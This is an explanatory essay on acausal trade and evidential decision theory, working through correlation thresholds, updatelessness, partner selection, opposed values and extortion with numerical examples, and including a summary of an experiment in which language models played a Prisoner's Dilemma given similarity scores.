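In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similarity score and let them decide how to use it. To explain the results, they define a "b-similarity equilibrium" for symmetric games, which look the same from every player's position. All players follow some strategy *s*, and one player considers switching to a different strategy. She believes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise stay with *s*. If no switch would raise her expected payoff, *s* is a b-similarity equilibrium.

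When *b* is 0, she expects to switch alone, so the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, she expects everyone to switch with her, so she compares only outcomes in which all players do the same thing, and she will want to leave any of these except the best.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Let *b* be the probability that if one player switches, the other does too. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects 1 × *b* + 3 × (1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is below 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 if *b* is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2. The formula *L*/*g* gives the same threshold,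 because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *L* = 1 and raises the other player's by *g* = 2.

With more than two options, the result can depend on where the players start. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price of $5, $4, $3 or $2. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller expects the other to match any change she makes with probability *b*. If both are charging $5, a seller who undercuts to $4 expects 4*b* + 6(1 − *b*) = 6 − 2*b*, so she stays at $5 if *b* is at least 1/2. If both are charging $4, a seller who goes up to $5 expects 5*b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 + 3*b*, which beats $4 only if *b* is above 2/3. When *b* is between 1/2 and 2/3, sellers already at $5 stay there but sellers at $4 don't move up, so reaching the best shared price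 takes more similarity than keeping it.

In the main test, nine models played the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to theirs, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model made every decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

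The threshold depends on how a model interprets the percentage. If a similarity of *X* means that the other agent copies the model's choice with probability *X* and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*X* and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. If it means that the other agent copies the model's choice with probability *X* and otherwise does the opposite, defecting is worth *X* + 3(1 − *X*), so the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in the models' written reasoning, though the first was more common.

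Changing the payoffs shifted the models' behaviour in the predicted direction. When mutual cooperation yields 5 or 10, the theoretical threshold falls to 20% or 10%, and three of the five models in this test began cooperating almost always somewhere between 10% and 30%. But the theory predicted their behaviour less well with more players. In a three-player game where each contribution of 1 is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, the threshold is again 1/2, yet the models cooperated much less readily.

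A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas or expert-level questions, and the choice of test made little difference to their behaviour. Only two of five models recognised that agreement on coin tosses or die rolls is uninformative, and even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when that score was 100%. Two models that both treat a coin-toss score as evidence of similarity will cooperate, but the score isn't a good estimate of *c*.

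The researchers then computed real similarity scores and had the models play each other. When the scores measured how often two models gave the same answers to expert-level questions, the average payoff was 1.02, hardly better than mutual defection. When the same models instead rated each other's answers and explanations to those questions, they judged themselves much more alike, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

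### Where an estimate of the correlation comes from

Agents in an acausal deal have no one to give them a similarity score, and past agreement is a poor substitute. Two agents may answer 95% of questions identically because they both know the answers, which reveals little about whether one would cooperate if the other did. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents kept making the same decision, the resulting data would show no correlation between their choices, since neither ever varied. The threshold uses the correlation as judged by an agent who is still uncertain what either of them will do.

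An agent can start from her uncertainty about how her counterpart thinks. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives the example of Alice, who is confident that her choice correlates with some algorithms and not with others, but doesn't know which kind Bob uses. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) If she thinks there is a 20% chance that her correlation with Bob is 0.9, and an 80% chance that it is zero, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. That is enough for the donation game if the same estimate applies to all 19 players, but not for a deal where $1 buys $3.

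Oesterheld doubts that an agent's choice is evidence only about very close copies of her. If it were, she would have little to gain from a deal, because those copies would mostly share her values. He replies that an agent can follow evidential decision theory with any values and with many different ways of assigning probabilities. This shows that agents with very different goals can share a way of deciding, but not how strongly their choices correlate, and he concedes that nobody can settle that without an agreed theory.

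He relies on large numbers of agents to make up for weak correlations. In his example, a billion agents each become 1% more likely to cooperate. He argues that the gain is nearly certain, unlike a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. Likewise, a billion mostly independent chances of 1% almost guarantee about 10 million extra cooperators.

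The argument depends on that independence. Suppose instead that an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that all the agents unlike her are correlated with her, and that otherwise none are. The expected number of extra cooperators is still 10 million, but she now has a 99% chance of getting none, and adding more agents doesn't change that. If an agent is unsure about the whole idea of acausal deals, some of her uncertainty is of this second kind.

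### Negative correlation

The correlation could also be negative, if some agents are less likely to cooperate when she does. Oesterheld replies that if we believe 0.1% of the agents who have considered this kind of cooperation practise it, and then learn that one randomly chosen agent does, we should raise our estimate slightly. A negative correlation would require us to lower it. Some eccentric agents might reason as she does and then do the opposite, but he thinks evolution would rarely produce them.

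An agent might deliberately try to become someone who does the opposite of what others do, so that her defecting would make it likely that they cooperate. But she would have to find out what they are doing. If she is already correlated with them, her decision to change herself is also evidence that they will make the same change, which would lead to more defection overall. If she isn't correlated with them, changing herself gains her nothing over just defecting.

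There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated the choices in a group of agents can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same, so three agents can't all be opposites, though they can all match. For larger groups, the limit follows because the variance of the number of cooperators can't be negative. Counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, Oesterheld finds that the average covariance between pairs in a group of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)).

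When all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, this means that the average *c* is at least −1/(*n* − 1). For the twenty players of the donation game, that is about −0.05, so on average a player's cooperation can mean at most one fewer cooperator among the others, whereas with perfect positive correlation it would mean 19 more. A particular agent could still be an exception to this average. The limit also counts everyone equally, while a deal can depend mainly on a few agents who could contribute a lot. But an agent with no reason to think she is unusual can expect the positive correlations to matter more.

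### Whether the correlation has a correct value

Two agents may disagree about *c* even if they agree about everything they could ever check. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $3, Bob has the same choice, and Ruth and Sam are advising her. Both think Bob has a 20% chance of paying if Alice keeps her dollar. If she pays, Ruth puts the chance at 80% and Sam at 30%. Ruth's estimate of *c* is therefore 0.6, so she tells Alice to pay. Sam's is 0.1, so he tells her to keep the dollar.

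Alice takes Sam's advice. Even if they later find out what Bob did, that can't show which adviser was right, because both made the same forecast for the case that occurred. Sam could give the same advice for years, and Alice could miss many profitable deals, without any of his tested predictions being wrong. An algorithm's output can be checked, at least in principle, but *c* compares two cases, only one of which will ever occur, so it depends partly on how the observer thinks about the other.

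If Alice and Bob estimate correlations by different methods, they may disagree about which agents a deal covers and fail to cooperate even though both would have gained. Oesterheld thinks there is probably a correct answer, but he expects it to depend on the probabilities an agent starts with, so the difficulty remains.

One reply is that people don't invent a new method for every unrealised case. Before Alice decides, Ruth and Sam use the same habits of reasoning for both possibilities, so she can test those habits against whichever possibility comes about. Over thousands of other questions, one adviser may turn out to predict better, and Alice would then have some reason to trust that adviser's estimates of correlation too. Capable agents everywhere might even converge on the same methods because those methods work best. Alternatively, Alice could occasionally pay just to see what happens,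 though such experiments could upset a working arrangement.

These replies help most when agents get regular feedback. Someone who makes a deal with agents beyond the reach of any signal never learns what they did, so she can't directly test either of her two conditional probabilities. She has to assume that methods which worked on nearby, familiar minds also work on distant ones. That may well be reasonable for a near-copy, but it is harder to defend the less the counterpart resembles anyone whose choices she has observed.

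### Why learning more can lower the correlation

An agent should not always want to know more about her counterpart, because the knowledge can destroy the correlation between their decisions. The postal worker's prediction did this in the donation game, and a prediction that the others would cooperate would have done the same. A player who knew that all 19 others would cooperate would still gain $5 by defecting.

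Such information helps each player who receives it, but if everyone receives it, they all have reason to defect and end up worse off. Oesterheld calls this principle "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

Oesterheld's remedy is to follow the plan one would have committed to before hearing the news, a policy called updatelessness. He illustrates it with a coin toss run by a perfect predictor. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have handed over $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses her $100. Oesterheld would still pay, and for the same reason he would cooperate despite the postal worker.

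Finnveden argues that an ordinary evidential reasoner wouldn't adopt this policy in full. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a game for them, in which either side can spend $1 to give the other $10. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose an updateless successor. If she chose one too, the two would almost certainly act alike, so hers would cooperate. But if her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do, she does better to choose one that always defects and save the dollar. She wants her successor to benefit those she herself was correlated with when she chose it, regardless of whom the successor is correlated with.

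### When an evidential reasoner should still look

Learning how similar a counterpart is differs from learning what the counterpart will do. Finnveden argues that an agent can safely seek information about similarity under a "no prediction" assumption, meaning that neither agent can observe or predict the other's choice, and that their choices correlate only because they may be following similar algorithms.

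In his simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. For a small fee, each can also check whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.1. If they think the two values are equally likely, their estimate is 0.3. Paying without checking would then be worth 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10, so neither would pay. If they check and pay only when the correlation is 0.5, each expects 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25 minus the fee, so checking makes a deal possible.

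This information is equally likely to raise the correlation to 0.5 or lower it to 0.1, so the average stays at 0.3. Learning Bob's actual choice would reduce the correlation to 0, whatever he had chosen. Finnveden concludes that in symmetrical cases like this one, agents should gather any evidence that could change their minds about whether a deal is worthwhile, provided that getting it takes few enough resources.

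Two agents may disagree about how correlated they are, because they may know different things. Suppose Alice thinks her correlation is 0.5 with Bob and zero with Carol. Bob thinks his is 0.5 with Carol and zero with Alice, and Carol thinks hers is 0.5 with Alice and zero with Bob. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Alice should therefore benefit Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, even though Alice doesn't think she can influence Carol.

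This also affects what she should investigate. Finnveden lets each agent pay $0.10 to find out whether one of these correlations is really 1 or 0, with both equally likely:

- If Alice checks her influence over Bob and pays only if it is real, she saves half of her payments. But her choice is evidence that Bob will make a similar check on his influence over Carol, so he will send her money only half as often. She expects $0.75 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15, which is less than if she hadn't looked.
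- If she checks whether Carol has influence over her, she again saves half of her payments. Bob's similar check concerns Alice's influence over him, so he still pays in every case where her choice matters. She expects $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

An agent should therefore find out who could influence her. She should find out whom she could influence only when that bears on something else. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. The conclusion depends on the no-prediction assumption, and it matches the ordinary advice when both sides see the same correlation.

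An agent who revises her plans every time she learns something has a reason to avoid learning some facts. If Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, they might both gain from a deal in which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. But once Alice learns that she is the powerful one, she may no longer have a reason to take part. Knowing how similar Bob is can help her decide whether to include him, but the deal can fall through if she learns too much about what each of them has to offer.

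## Finding which types of counterpart make a deal worthwhile

An agent can be similar enough to the reducer of suffering for a deal and still be a poor partner, because it may have nothing to give her or want nothing she could supply. Similarity determines how correlated their decisions are, but what a type contributes and what she must give up to cover it depend on its values and circumstances.

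### When leaving some agents out pays

Suppose 100 agents reason much as the decider does. She loses 1 unit of value by helping any one of them and gains 3 if that agent helps her in return, which only sixty of them can do. Her correlation with each agent is 0.5, so covering one who can reciprocate brings her an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units, more than the 1 she loses. Covering any of the other forty loses her 1 unit and brings her nothing.

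| Whom she helps | Cost | Expected return | Net | Net per agent in the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 90 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Only the 60 who can reciprocate | 60 | 90 | +30 | +0.3 |

If a share *r* of the agents can reciprocate, helping all of them is worth 1.5*r* − 1 per agent, so she breaks even when *r* is two-thirds. If 70 in 100 can reciprocate, the unrestricted deal would gain her 0.05 per agent, compared with 0.35 for the restricted one. The break-even share rises as the correlation falls, reaching 100% at a correlation of 1/3, the usual threshold when giving up 1 provides a benefit of 3.

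To use the restriction, she needs a feature that she can infer without meeting the agents and that tends to go with being able to reciprocate. Suppose a feature fits 90% of the agents who can reciprocate and 30% of those who can't. She then helps 54 + 12 = 66 agents, gives up 66, and expects 54 × 1.5 = 81 back, so she gains 15, half of what perfect sorting would give her. If the feature fitted 70% of those who can't reciprocate, she would help 82 agents, expect the same 81 back, and lose 1. With these figures, she gains only if the feature is less than three-quarters as common among agents who can't reciprocate as among those who can.

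She must also be able to limit her help to the counterparts she chooses. When the reducer of suffering creates some art, she pleases capable and powerless art lovers alike, whatever rule she follows. But pleasing the powerless ones takes no extra effort, so she has no reason to exclude them. The example therefore works better for a choice among a hundred value systems, each with a different goal, than for a choice among a hundred art lovers. It also assumes that excluding the forty doesn't make the sixty less likely to help, which Oesterheld would dispute.

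### What a partner has to be like

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from this kind of cooperation. Two of them are that the agent cares about the state of the world, not only its own actions and experiences, and that it cares about what happens where other cooperators live. If it doesn't care about anything that happens where the decider acts, she can't give it a reason to take part. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* gives the example of agents who want to eat ice cream themselves. Nobody in another region can help them do that, but if they want there to be green triangles on Earth because they find the idea funny, people on Earth could make some.

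A moral rule can concern only one's own conduct or everyone's. Someone whose only concern about lying is that she must not do it herself gains nothing when a distant stranger tells the truth, but someone who dislikes lying by anyone gains a little. Oesterheld thinks that most people's values include at least some concern of the second kind. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, only 23.6% of philosophers described their ethics as consequentialist, yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Oesterheld is less sure how far people's concern extends, since most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charities that work far away.

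His clearest example of a counterpart that fails the test is an imaginary species, the Namuhs, who think about acausal cooperation even more readily than humans do. They care only about other Namuhs, whose bodies can't exist under our laws of physics. They don't value even simulated Namuhs, so we can't do anything for them, however strongly our decisions correlate with theirs. Few real values are this narrow. Namuhs who valued all conscious beings but believed that only Namuhs were conscious would pass the test if they turned out to be wrong about humans.

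A partner also needs the power to affect what the decider values. The art lover in a miserable world has that power, but the one in a poor and backward civilization doesn't. Oesterheld describes a civilization of mathematicians who care only about new and interesting mathematical knowledge. They are better at mathematics than anyone else in the universe but not particularly good at anything else, including relieving misery, so they would make poor partners for the agent who wants to reduce suffering. She would be no use to them either, because they will probably find any theorem she could prove. If they realise that nobody can help them, they have little reason to join a deal.

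The decider then has to be able to guess what the partner wants. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in that getting one small part wrong can ruin the result. A mind that understood everything about human values except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, an outsider acting on guesses would rarely benefit the partner.

Oesterheld accepts that values are fragile, but not to this degree. He would much prefer a world of endlessly repeated happiness, even if it may be dull, to a world full of suffering, though he allows that agents with other values might judge differently. He also points out that a cooperator doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. If the values of evolved agents fill a fairly compact region, with many intermediate views between the common ones, a bad guess about one group's values will often benefit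 another group. But if they form small clusters with nothing in between, a near miss benefits nobody. On Earth, many people follow the Bible or the Quran, but few follow a mixture of the two. Oesterheld thinks this is partly an accident of history, and that a large enough universe would also contain mixtures, such as a Bible that requires fasting during Ramadan.

*ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds a reason for optimism. Even if we can deal with only a narrow set of agents, their values may be roughly typical of all civilizations that evolved, and we can infer more about that larger set.

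### Competing for the same steel

The last of Oesterheld's conditions is that both sides end up better off if both cooperate. This fails when every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. For example, a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible might rule one universe, and a king who wants as many staples as possible might rule another. Each universe has a hundred tons of steel, and each ton makes one crate of either product. If both rulers make only the product they want, the queen gets 100 crates of paperclips. If each ruler gives half of the steel to the other's product, she still gets 100 crates, 50 from each universe. The same is true of the king's staples, so neither ruler gains from the deal, however similar they are.

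The result depends on how output grows with the amount of steel. Oesterheld describes a version in which production becomes more efficient as it expands. If *t* tons make *t*²/100 crates, a ruler who specialises still gets 100, but the two half-shares yield only 25 + 25 = 50, so cooperation does harm. If production instead becomes less efficient, so that *t* tons make 10√*t* crates, the half-shares yield about 71 + 71 = 142 and both rulers gain.

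In the last case, the queen loses only about half a crate of paperclips by diverting her first ton, while the king gains ten crates of staples. Treutlein connects this with Robin Hanson's idea of "marginal charity". An agent who has put all her effort into her own goal gains least from the last of that effort, so she loses almost nothing by shifting a little of it towards someone else's goal. If her losses rise steeply as she shifts more, the opportunities to help at little loss run out almost at once, and very little trade is possible.

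Oesterheld expects pure conflicts over resources to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous. He also doubts that agents are usually much better at serving their own values than other people's, since money and influence are useful for almost any goal. One exception is knowledge, since the queen may serve the king badly simply because she doesn't know exactly which staples he likes.

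### Values that are easy to serve from a distance

Stuart Armstrong's series of posts *Acausal trade* (2017) addresses a similar question about utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Some utility functions make an agent much easier to trade with than others do.

In Armstrong's ideal trade, one agent likes staples, the other likes green objects, and both make green staples. The two aims are nearly independent, so serving one takes almost nothing away from the other. A single act can serve both parties in full, which is better for the decider than merely not competing over steel. But she has to check each pair of aims separately, because making staples is compatible with making things green or making them blue, while the two colours compete for the same surface.

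Popular values are also better candidates because more agents hold them and can give something back. If one contribution benefits everyone who shares a value, a more popular value brings a larger return for the same contribution.

Simple values are easier to guess, especially when agents start from different information. Armstrong distinguishes this from how simple they are to promote. Suppose an agent wants as large a network as possible in which every member knows every other member's name. That goal is simple to describe, but people in another region can't add to the network because they can't learn the existing members' names or make themselves known to them. The agent can gain from ordinary cooperation but not from an acausal deal.

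It also matters whether extra units of the desired thing keep adding value. Suppose a million people exist with an average welfare of 8, and a distant partner creates another million with a welfare of 6. Total welfare rises from 8 million to 14 million, but average welfare falls from 8 to 7. Someone who values the total gains a great deal, but someone who values the average would have preferred the partner to do nothing. Armstrong calls average-style values almost untradable. That seems a little strong, because a partner could still raise the average by improving lives that already exist. But the decider can't work out what such an agent gains from her by looking at her own region alone. Treutlein therefore leaves average utilitarians out of most of his analysis, which assumes that contributions from different regions add up.

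Values with diminishing returns fall between the two. Armstrong's example is an agent who values unique, flourishing humans and for whom a second copy of the same person adds little. Such agents also respond differently to uncertainty about how many others are helping them. If value rises in proportion to the number of helpers, a 1% chance of a hundred helpers is worth as much as one certain helper. If it rises with the square root of the number, the certain helper is worth 1 and the gamble only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. An agent with diminishing returns may therefore reject a deal that depends on a small chance of a huge number of partners.

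Finally, partners can disagree about which deals are fair. Armstrong expects that agents who accept a wide range of terms as fair will find the most partners, although they will probably gain less from each one.

### Opposed aims and extortion

Agents who love green and agents who love blue conflict only because they want the same materials, so with unlimited materials both could have all they wanted. But an agent who wants to reduce suffering would object to what a sadist did with his resources to create as much suffering as possible, even if he had taken none of hers.

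Armstrong counts two utility functions as opposed when each agent would rather have a trading partner maximise nothing than maximise a mixture of the two. This requires at least one of the functions to have what he calls a negative side, meaning agents in a disconnected region can make things worse by its standards. An agent who counts staples has no negative side, since distant agents can fail to make staples but can't take away the ones she has. The reducer of suffering has one, because distant agents can create suffering.

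Agents with opposed goals may still find a deal, but often all one can offer the other is to stop pursuing the goal they disagree about. A sadist might stop promoting suffering if an agent that wants to reduce suffering stopped trying to reduce it. If neither cares about anything else, this gains them nothing overall. If both also enjoy music, they could put the effort they save into music, and both would benefit. So partly opposed goals need not rule out a type of counterpart, though they limit what the deal can include.

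A negative side also exposes an agent to extortion. One of Treutlein's games shows how much the agent could lose. If neither player cooperates, each gets 3, and if both do, each gets 4. If only one does, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. The second player also has a spiteful option, which gives him 2 and the first player −3.

Treutlein divides the gains using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. If having no deal means 3 each, the solution is mutual cooperation, with 4 each. But if it means that the second player carries out his threat, the first player's gains are measured from −3 and the second's from 2. The product is then largest when they mix mutual cooperation with outcomes that favour the second player. On average he gets 4.75 and the first player gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 she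 would have got if neither had ever thought about cooperating.

Treutlein thinks coercion should play no part in ECL, because nobody makes explicit threats. A distant sadist can't tell the reducer of suffering what he will do if she refuses, and he never finds out whether she gave in. But Treutlein allows that if agents settle on terms by imagining a negotiation, they might imagine threats too. An agent who wants to prevent something, such as suffering, therefore has some reason to be wary of partners who would measure a deal against the worst they could do to her. If the harm they could do never leads her to offer better terms, others have less reason to take it into account.

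### How the partner sees the decider

*Acausal trade* describes agents who join a group of traders only if they expect to gain, given who is likely to be in it. If the potential partners of the reducer of suffering behave like this, a type that is favourable to her will deal with her only if she is also favourable to it, judged by its own beliefs.

Treutlein gives a condition for when a type of agent gains from a compromise. When there are very many agents, what an agent does for herself hardly affects her total, which depends almost entirely on what the others do. A type gains if the benefit it gets from other types exceeds what it loses because agents of its own type now spend less on their shared goal. The benefit is weighted by how common the type believes the other types are, and the loss by how common it believes its own type is.

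Suppose there are only reducers of suffering and art lovers, and that everyone will follow whatever compromise they reach. Each agent would give up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 3 units of the other type's goal. Reducers of suffering think that half of the other agents are art lovers, so they expect an average gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit per other agent. Art lovers think that only 10% of the other agents are reducers of suffering, so they expect 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 units and refuse.

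The art lovers would agree to give up less. If the reducers of suffering still give up a full unit each, the art lovers break even by giving up a third of a unit each, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.1 × 3. But each art lover would then produce only 1 unit for the reducers of suffering, whose expected gain would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. No deal at this rate of exchange would give both types an expected gain, even though art lovers are capable, willing in principle and, by her estimate, extremely common. A better rate of exchange would allow some trade on a smaller scale, with the compounding losses that Armstrong calls a "double decrease".

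Treutlein points out that the outcome is the same whether a type can do little for others or others merely believe that it is rare. To judge how good a partner someone would be, an agent has to ask how common that partner thinks the agent's own type is.

Two agents can disagree about how common a type is even if they started with the same probabilities and neither has made a mistake. Armstrong notes that an agent can take her own existence as evidence that her type is fairly common, while agents of other types have no such evidence. Suppose everyone starts out 99% sure that only one agent in a million is a reducer of suffering, and gives a 1% chance that one in ten is. A reducer of suffering who treats herself as a random draw from all agents will become about 99.9% confident that her type is common, because she would be very unlikely to belong to it if it were rare. She will estimate that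 about 10% of agents are like her. An art lover who reasons the same way will estimate that about 0.09% of agents are reducers of suffering.

She cannot tell him that she exists. Other agents who want to reduce suffering will share her estimate, but they already want what she wants, so she gains nothing by trading with them. Between two equally capable partners, she should prefer the one whose evidence would lead it to expect agents like her to exist.

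### An unusual agent in charge

Armstrong extends this problem to an agent who is unusual even among her own people. In a large population of humans who all want the same thing, one person will decide what humanity as a whole pursues. The person chosen happens to make decisions in a way that has no connection with how the others make theirs. Distant agents can't know this, so they can only consider what the person in charge would probably do, and she is just one of many people who could have been chosen. In a population of a million, her choice therefore makes only a one-in-a-million difference to how those agents treat humanity.

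If the distant agents' help is worth 3 and she must give up 1 to cooperate, she can expect to gain only 0.000003 in return. If she keeps her resources, humanity still gets almost all the help it would have had. Armstrong concludes that such an agent can rationally stay out of acausal trade entirely. She has even more reason to stay out if her values differ from everyone else's, because the outside help then goes to a goal she doesn't share. He adds that there may be no acausal trade at all if all agents are unusual enough and want sufficiently different things.

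The argument works only if the leader decides in an unusual way, and holding an unusual position isn't enough. A leader who thinks like the rest of the population, but defects because she was only one of a million candidates, repeats the mistake Dennis made in the donation game when he made an exception for himself. Distant agents who can foresee that any leader would do the same will offer humanity nothing. Armstrong recognises this limit, saying that a community can't plan to benefit from the loophole because an uncooperative leader would then no longer be unlikely.

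Even if a leader really is unusual, whether she should join depends on how many distant agents there are. Suppose a billion of them could each contribute 3, and her choice raises the probability that each one does so by one in a million. She then gives up 1 for an expected gain of 3,000. At that probability, she should stay out only if the total help at stake is worth less than a million times what she would give up. Armstrong himself allows that there could be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens despite all the obstacles.

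The leader in Armstrong's case is unusual among humans, but she may have many counterparts elsewhere. She needs her decisions to correlate with those of agents who could help her, wherever they are. If one civilization in a million ends up with a leader who decides as she does, a trillion civilizations contain a million such leaders, even if none of them has much in common with their own subjects. They could be good partners for her if their goals vary, but they have nothing to trade if they all want what she wants.

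Her answer also changes if she decides before anyone knows who will be in charge. A policy of cooperating then carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 and still raises the expected help from outside by 3 millionths, for a net expected gain of 2 millionths. Once she is in charge, the loss is certain and the benefit is as small as before. *Acausal trade* mostly sets aside agreements that agents would have made before they existed or knew who they were, and Armstrong's unusual agent likewise decides after learning her position. An updateless agent would cooperate even with a single distant partner.

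## Comparing a deal with one counterpart and a deal between whole groups

A deal between everyone who shares an agent's values and everyone who shares her counterpart's values might benefit both sides, even though she may conclude that no deal is worthwhile if she considers one counterpart at a time. Finnveden derives a condition for each case, and the two conditions differ because of the agents who share the first agent's values.

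### When two agents can find terms

Alice is agent 1 and Bob is agent 2. If both follow a deal, Alice gives up *L*₁ and gains *g*₁ from what Bob does, while Bob gives up *L*₂ and gains *g*₂ from what Alice does. Alice thinks that her following the deal raises by *c*₁₂ the probability that Bob follows it, and Bob thinks that his following it raises by *c*₂₁ the probability that Alice does. The two correlations can differ. The deal is good for Alice if *c*₁₂ × *g*₁ > *L*₁, and good for Bob if *c*₂₁ × *g*₂ > *L*₂.

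Now suppose that Bob can choose how much to contribute. If he multiplies his contribution by *k*, he gives up *k* × *L*₂ and Alice gains *k* × *g*₁. A larger *k* makes the deal better for Alice and worse for Bob. To find out whether any value suits both, divide what each expects to receive by what each gives up:

Alice: *k* × *c*₁₂ × *g*₁ / *L*₁

Bob: *c*₂₁ × *g*₂ / (*k* × *L*₂)

Both ratios have to be above 1. If they are, their product is above 1 too, and *k* cancels when we multiply them. Conversely, if the product is above 1, Bob can pick the *k* that makes the two ratios equal, and each is then above 1. So a deal exists exactly when

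*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁ × (*g*₂/*L*₁) × (*g*₁/*L*₂) > 1

The fraction *g*₂/*L*₁ is the good Alice does for Bob per unit she gives up, which Finnveden calls her leverage at helping him. The other fraction is Bob's leverage at helping her. The condition is the same if Alice is the one who can adjust her contribution. It doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, because measuring her utility in units half as large would double both *g*₁ and *L*₁.

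In the earlier game where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice, her leverage is 5 and his is 1. If both correlations are 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, which is above 1, so a deal exists. Finnveden suggests that Bob transfer $2.33. At that amount *x*, Alice's expected gain, 0.5*x* − 1, equals Bob's, 2.5 − *x*, and each gains about $0.17. If both correlations were 0.4, the product would be 0.8, and no deal would exist because Alice would need more than $2.50 and Bob wouldn't send more than $2.

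The condition shows that acceptable terms exist, but not which ones to choose. The Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein uses, would have Bob send $2.25 instead of $2.33. Making the two ratios equal would have him send about $2.24. The amounts are close here because the range of acceptable terms is narrow. Equal gains are also easy to define in dollars, but much harder to define when one side wants paperclips and the other wants staples.

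Because Bob can adjust his contribution, a strong correlation on one side can make up for a weak one on the other. If Alice's correlation is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.25, the product is 1.125, and if Bob sends $1.20, Alice expects to gain $0.08 and Bob $0.05. Without that flexibility, a product above 1 isn't enough for both to gain. If Bob could send only $3 or nothing in the original game, the product would still be 1.25, but he would expect to lose $0.50 by sending $3.

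Finnveden's next example has a larger difference in leverage. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, so the product is

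0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06

No deal is possible between Alice and Bob, and they are far from one. For each paperclip Alice gives up, she would need Bob to make more than ten. He expects 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 staples from her, so he would make at most 0.6 paperclips. With these leverages, if the two correlations were equal, each would have to exceed 1/√6, or about 0.41, for a deal to be possible.

### When agents with the same values decide too

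In a very large universe, Alice is one of many paperclip makers in her situation, and Bob is one of many staple makers in his. Finnveden supposes that if Alice follows the deal, each of the other paperclip makers is 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and that the same holds among the staple makers. The correlation between the two groups is still 0.1. Alice values paperclips wherever they exist, so she loses something whenever another paperclip maker gives some up.

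Suppose there are a million other agents of each kind. Every paperclip maker who follows the deal gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and every staple maker who follows it gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips.

| | Alice and Bob alone | Groups of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips Alice expects to lose | 1 | 200,000 |
| Paperclips she expects to gain | 0.1*k* | 100,000*k* |
| She gains if *k* is | above 10 | above 2 |
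| Staples Bob expects to gain | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| Staples he expects to lose | *k* | 200,000*k* |
| He gains if *k* is | below 0.6 | below 3 |

The group figures leave out what Alice and Bob themselves give up, which is negligible compared with the rest. Any *k* between 2 and 3 now works. If *k* is 2.5, Alice's decision to follow the deal is worth an expected 50,000 paperclips to her, and Bob's is worth 100,000 staples to him.

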